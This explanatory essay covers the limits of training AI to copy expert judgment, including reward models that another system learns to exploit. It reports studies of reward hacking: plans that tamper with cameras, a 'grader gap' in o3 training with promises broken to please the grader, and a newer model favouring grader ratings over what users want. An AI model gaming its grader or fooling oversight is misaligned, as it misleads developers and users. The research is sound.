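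*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives a more everyday example of the difficulty, an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for crisps and has been controlling it by buying only small bags, but the pantry soon fills the kitchen with large ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but not what the owner wants. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, similarly, a system that learns what radiologists say about X-rays doesn't necessarily learn their expert judgment. Radiologists get tired, and some studies suggest that their errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. They may also expect a positive X-ray after several negative ones, or ignore how common each disease is.

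The evidence on judge models suggests that an algorithm which simply predicts the radiologist will copy only some of these biases, although Kleinberg and colleagues write that it will automate all of them. If X-rays arrive in random order, tiredness and the previous few results are unrelated to what the current X-ray shows. Their effects are then occasion noise, which a model that sees only the current image will largely average out. If tired radiologists mostly err in one direction, such as missing tumours, the model will keep the average of that error. It will fully copy the radiologist's failure to consider how common a disease is, because that affects every X-ray in the same way.

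### Assumptions and evidence that can separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since behaviour alone can't justify those judgments, people must share some assumptions about what humans tend to want and the mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a small set of them into AI systems.

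The most common assumption about how people's choices reflect their goals is that they choose better options more often than worse ones. This handles lapses well, because a lapse is not what the person usually does, but it misreads repeated mistakes as preferences. If a loan officer keeps lending to old firms by mistake, a system with this assumption will conclude that she likes old firms. Richer assumptions can do better. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planning only so far ahead, acting, and then planning again, so its system can infer what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Christiano doubts that anyone can extend this approach to human conduct in general, since a full account of how people fall short would be about as hard to write as a full account of what they do.

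Repeat judgments can separate the loan officer's lapses from her habits, provided she doesn't vary her answers on purpose, but they can't show which habits are mistakes. The bank can test a habit by giving her new information. If it shows her that old firms fail as often as new ones and she stops favouring old firms, she was probably mistaken about the risk. If she still favours them, she may want to support them. This test assumes that her informed choices reflect her goals better than her uninformed ones do. Christiano's imaginary table can't replace that assumption, because it already includes what she would do after seeing the figures but doesn't show whether to trust that response or her earlier one. Most people would readily accept the assumption, though, and it is much less demanding than a complete theory of human error.

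Outcome data can resolve the question once people agree on the goal. Repayment records will show how much her leniency costs the bank, but not whether the bank should support old firms anyway. Some alignment research can also rely on measured outcomes. In August 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce one measurable fault at a time in other AI systems. An objective benchmark determined whether each method worked, so no one could accept a bad method by misjudging it. But people mostly use copies of experts when they lack such data, and they can't collect examples of disasters to learn which decisions cause them.

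### When another system learns to please the copy

Developers can also use the copy as a *reward model* rather than having it make decisions itself. Another system produces answers, the copy scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training therefore steers that system towards whatever the copy overrates, whereas if the copy judged cases that arrived independently of it, its mistakes would matter only as often as the relevant cases happened to come up.

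A copy of the loan officer shows the difference. Say that one application in 1,000 comes from a failing business hidden inside a respectable old company, and that the copy rates such applications above all others. A bank that uses the copy to judge ordinary applications will lose little. Now a broker gets software that drafts many versions of each application and submits the version with the highest score. If each draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the old-company trick, the risk depends on the number of drafts:

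| Drafts the software tries | Chance that it submits one using the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The copy is equally accurate on ordinary applications in every row. Training can find such tricks much faster than random drafting, because each success makes the system more likely to try the trick again.

Removing occasion noise offers little protection against a search for high-scoring drafts. If a human judge scores the drafts, the search will also pick some that she read in a generous mood, but a second reading usually exposes them. A copy that rereads a draft makes the same mistake and gives the same high score. To catch the mistake, the bank would need to show some of the highest-scoring applications to the officer's colleagues, or to copies of officers who don't share her fondness for old firms.

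*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version, in which a powerful system searches for plans whose predicted results look good to people through cameras. Some plans interfere with the cameras so that the people in view seem happy whatever is really happening. A perfect copy of the person watching would approve of such a plan, because that person would too.

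Højmark and colleagues measured whether training makes a model follow what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of the same model further on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred a certain style of computer code and that the developers preferred another style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the model uses a style when the grader is the one that prefers it:

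$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it}) - \text{rate}(\text{developers prefer it})$$

This is the same remedy as showing the loan officer new figures. We can't tell the two motives apart from behaviour in normal conditions, so the experimenter changes a belief and observes what else changes.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small. A test of honesty gave a similar result to the grader comparison. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise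 far more than the early version's did.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one coding style, this model's gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second model trained this way, which seemed to have learned this behavior less strongly.

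The o3 results come from a single training run, and its graders were not copies of particular experts. But the method doesn't depend on who or what the grader is, and a system that learns to please graders in general would presumably try to please a copy of an expert too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, based on his own experience rather than measurement. He found it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

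### Models in place of safety researchers

AI companies may soon want models that imitate experienced safety researchers. If AI systems do more and more of the research on AI, people may need to automate safety research too, and someone or something will have to decide which projects are worth doing. Baig and colleagues collected their ratings to test whether current models can make that decision as experienced researchers do.

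Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals for each question. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. A model is given both proposals and has to identify which one that researcher preferred.

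| | Agreement with the researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Lowest-scoring model | about 41% |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5) | 60% |
| Other researchers, estimated | 77% |

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best result is only narrowly above guessing. The 77% is also an estimate, often based on comparing scores from two different researchers, one for each proposal. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

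The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The researchers revised their ratings after discussing the proposals with a colleague, which the models had no chance to do. One reader commenting on the announcement of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models were also general-purpose systems that had not been trained to imitate these researchers. Some improved when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' preferences, but others didn't. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

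Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. An AI system trained to write proposals that such a judge rates highly would soon learn to restate the question and answer it point by point, whether or not the research was worth doing.

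Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. But even a model that matched the researchers' 77% might be a poor guide, because the labels record what one researcher preferred, not which project would have taught people more. If safety researchers as a group overrate a fashionable technique, a model that agrees with them will overrate it too, and a model that judges it more accurately will score lower. Carrying out a sample of the proposals on which researchers and models disagree would show whose preferences lead to more useful results, though this could take years for research on risks from systems that do not yet exist.
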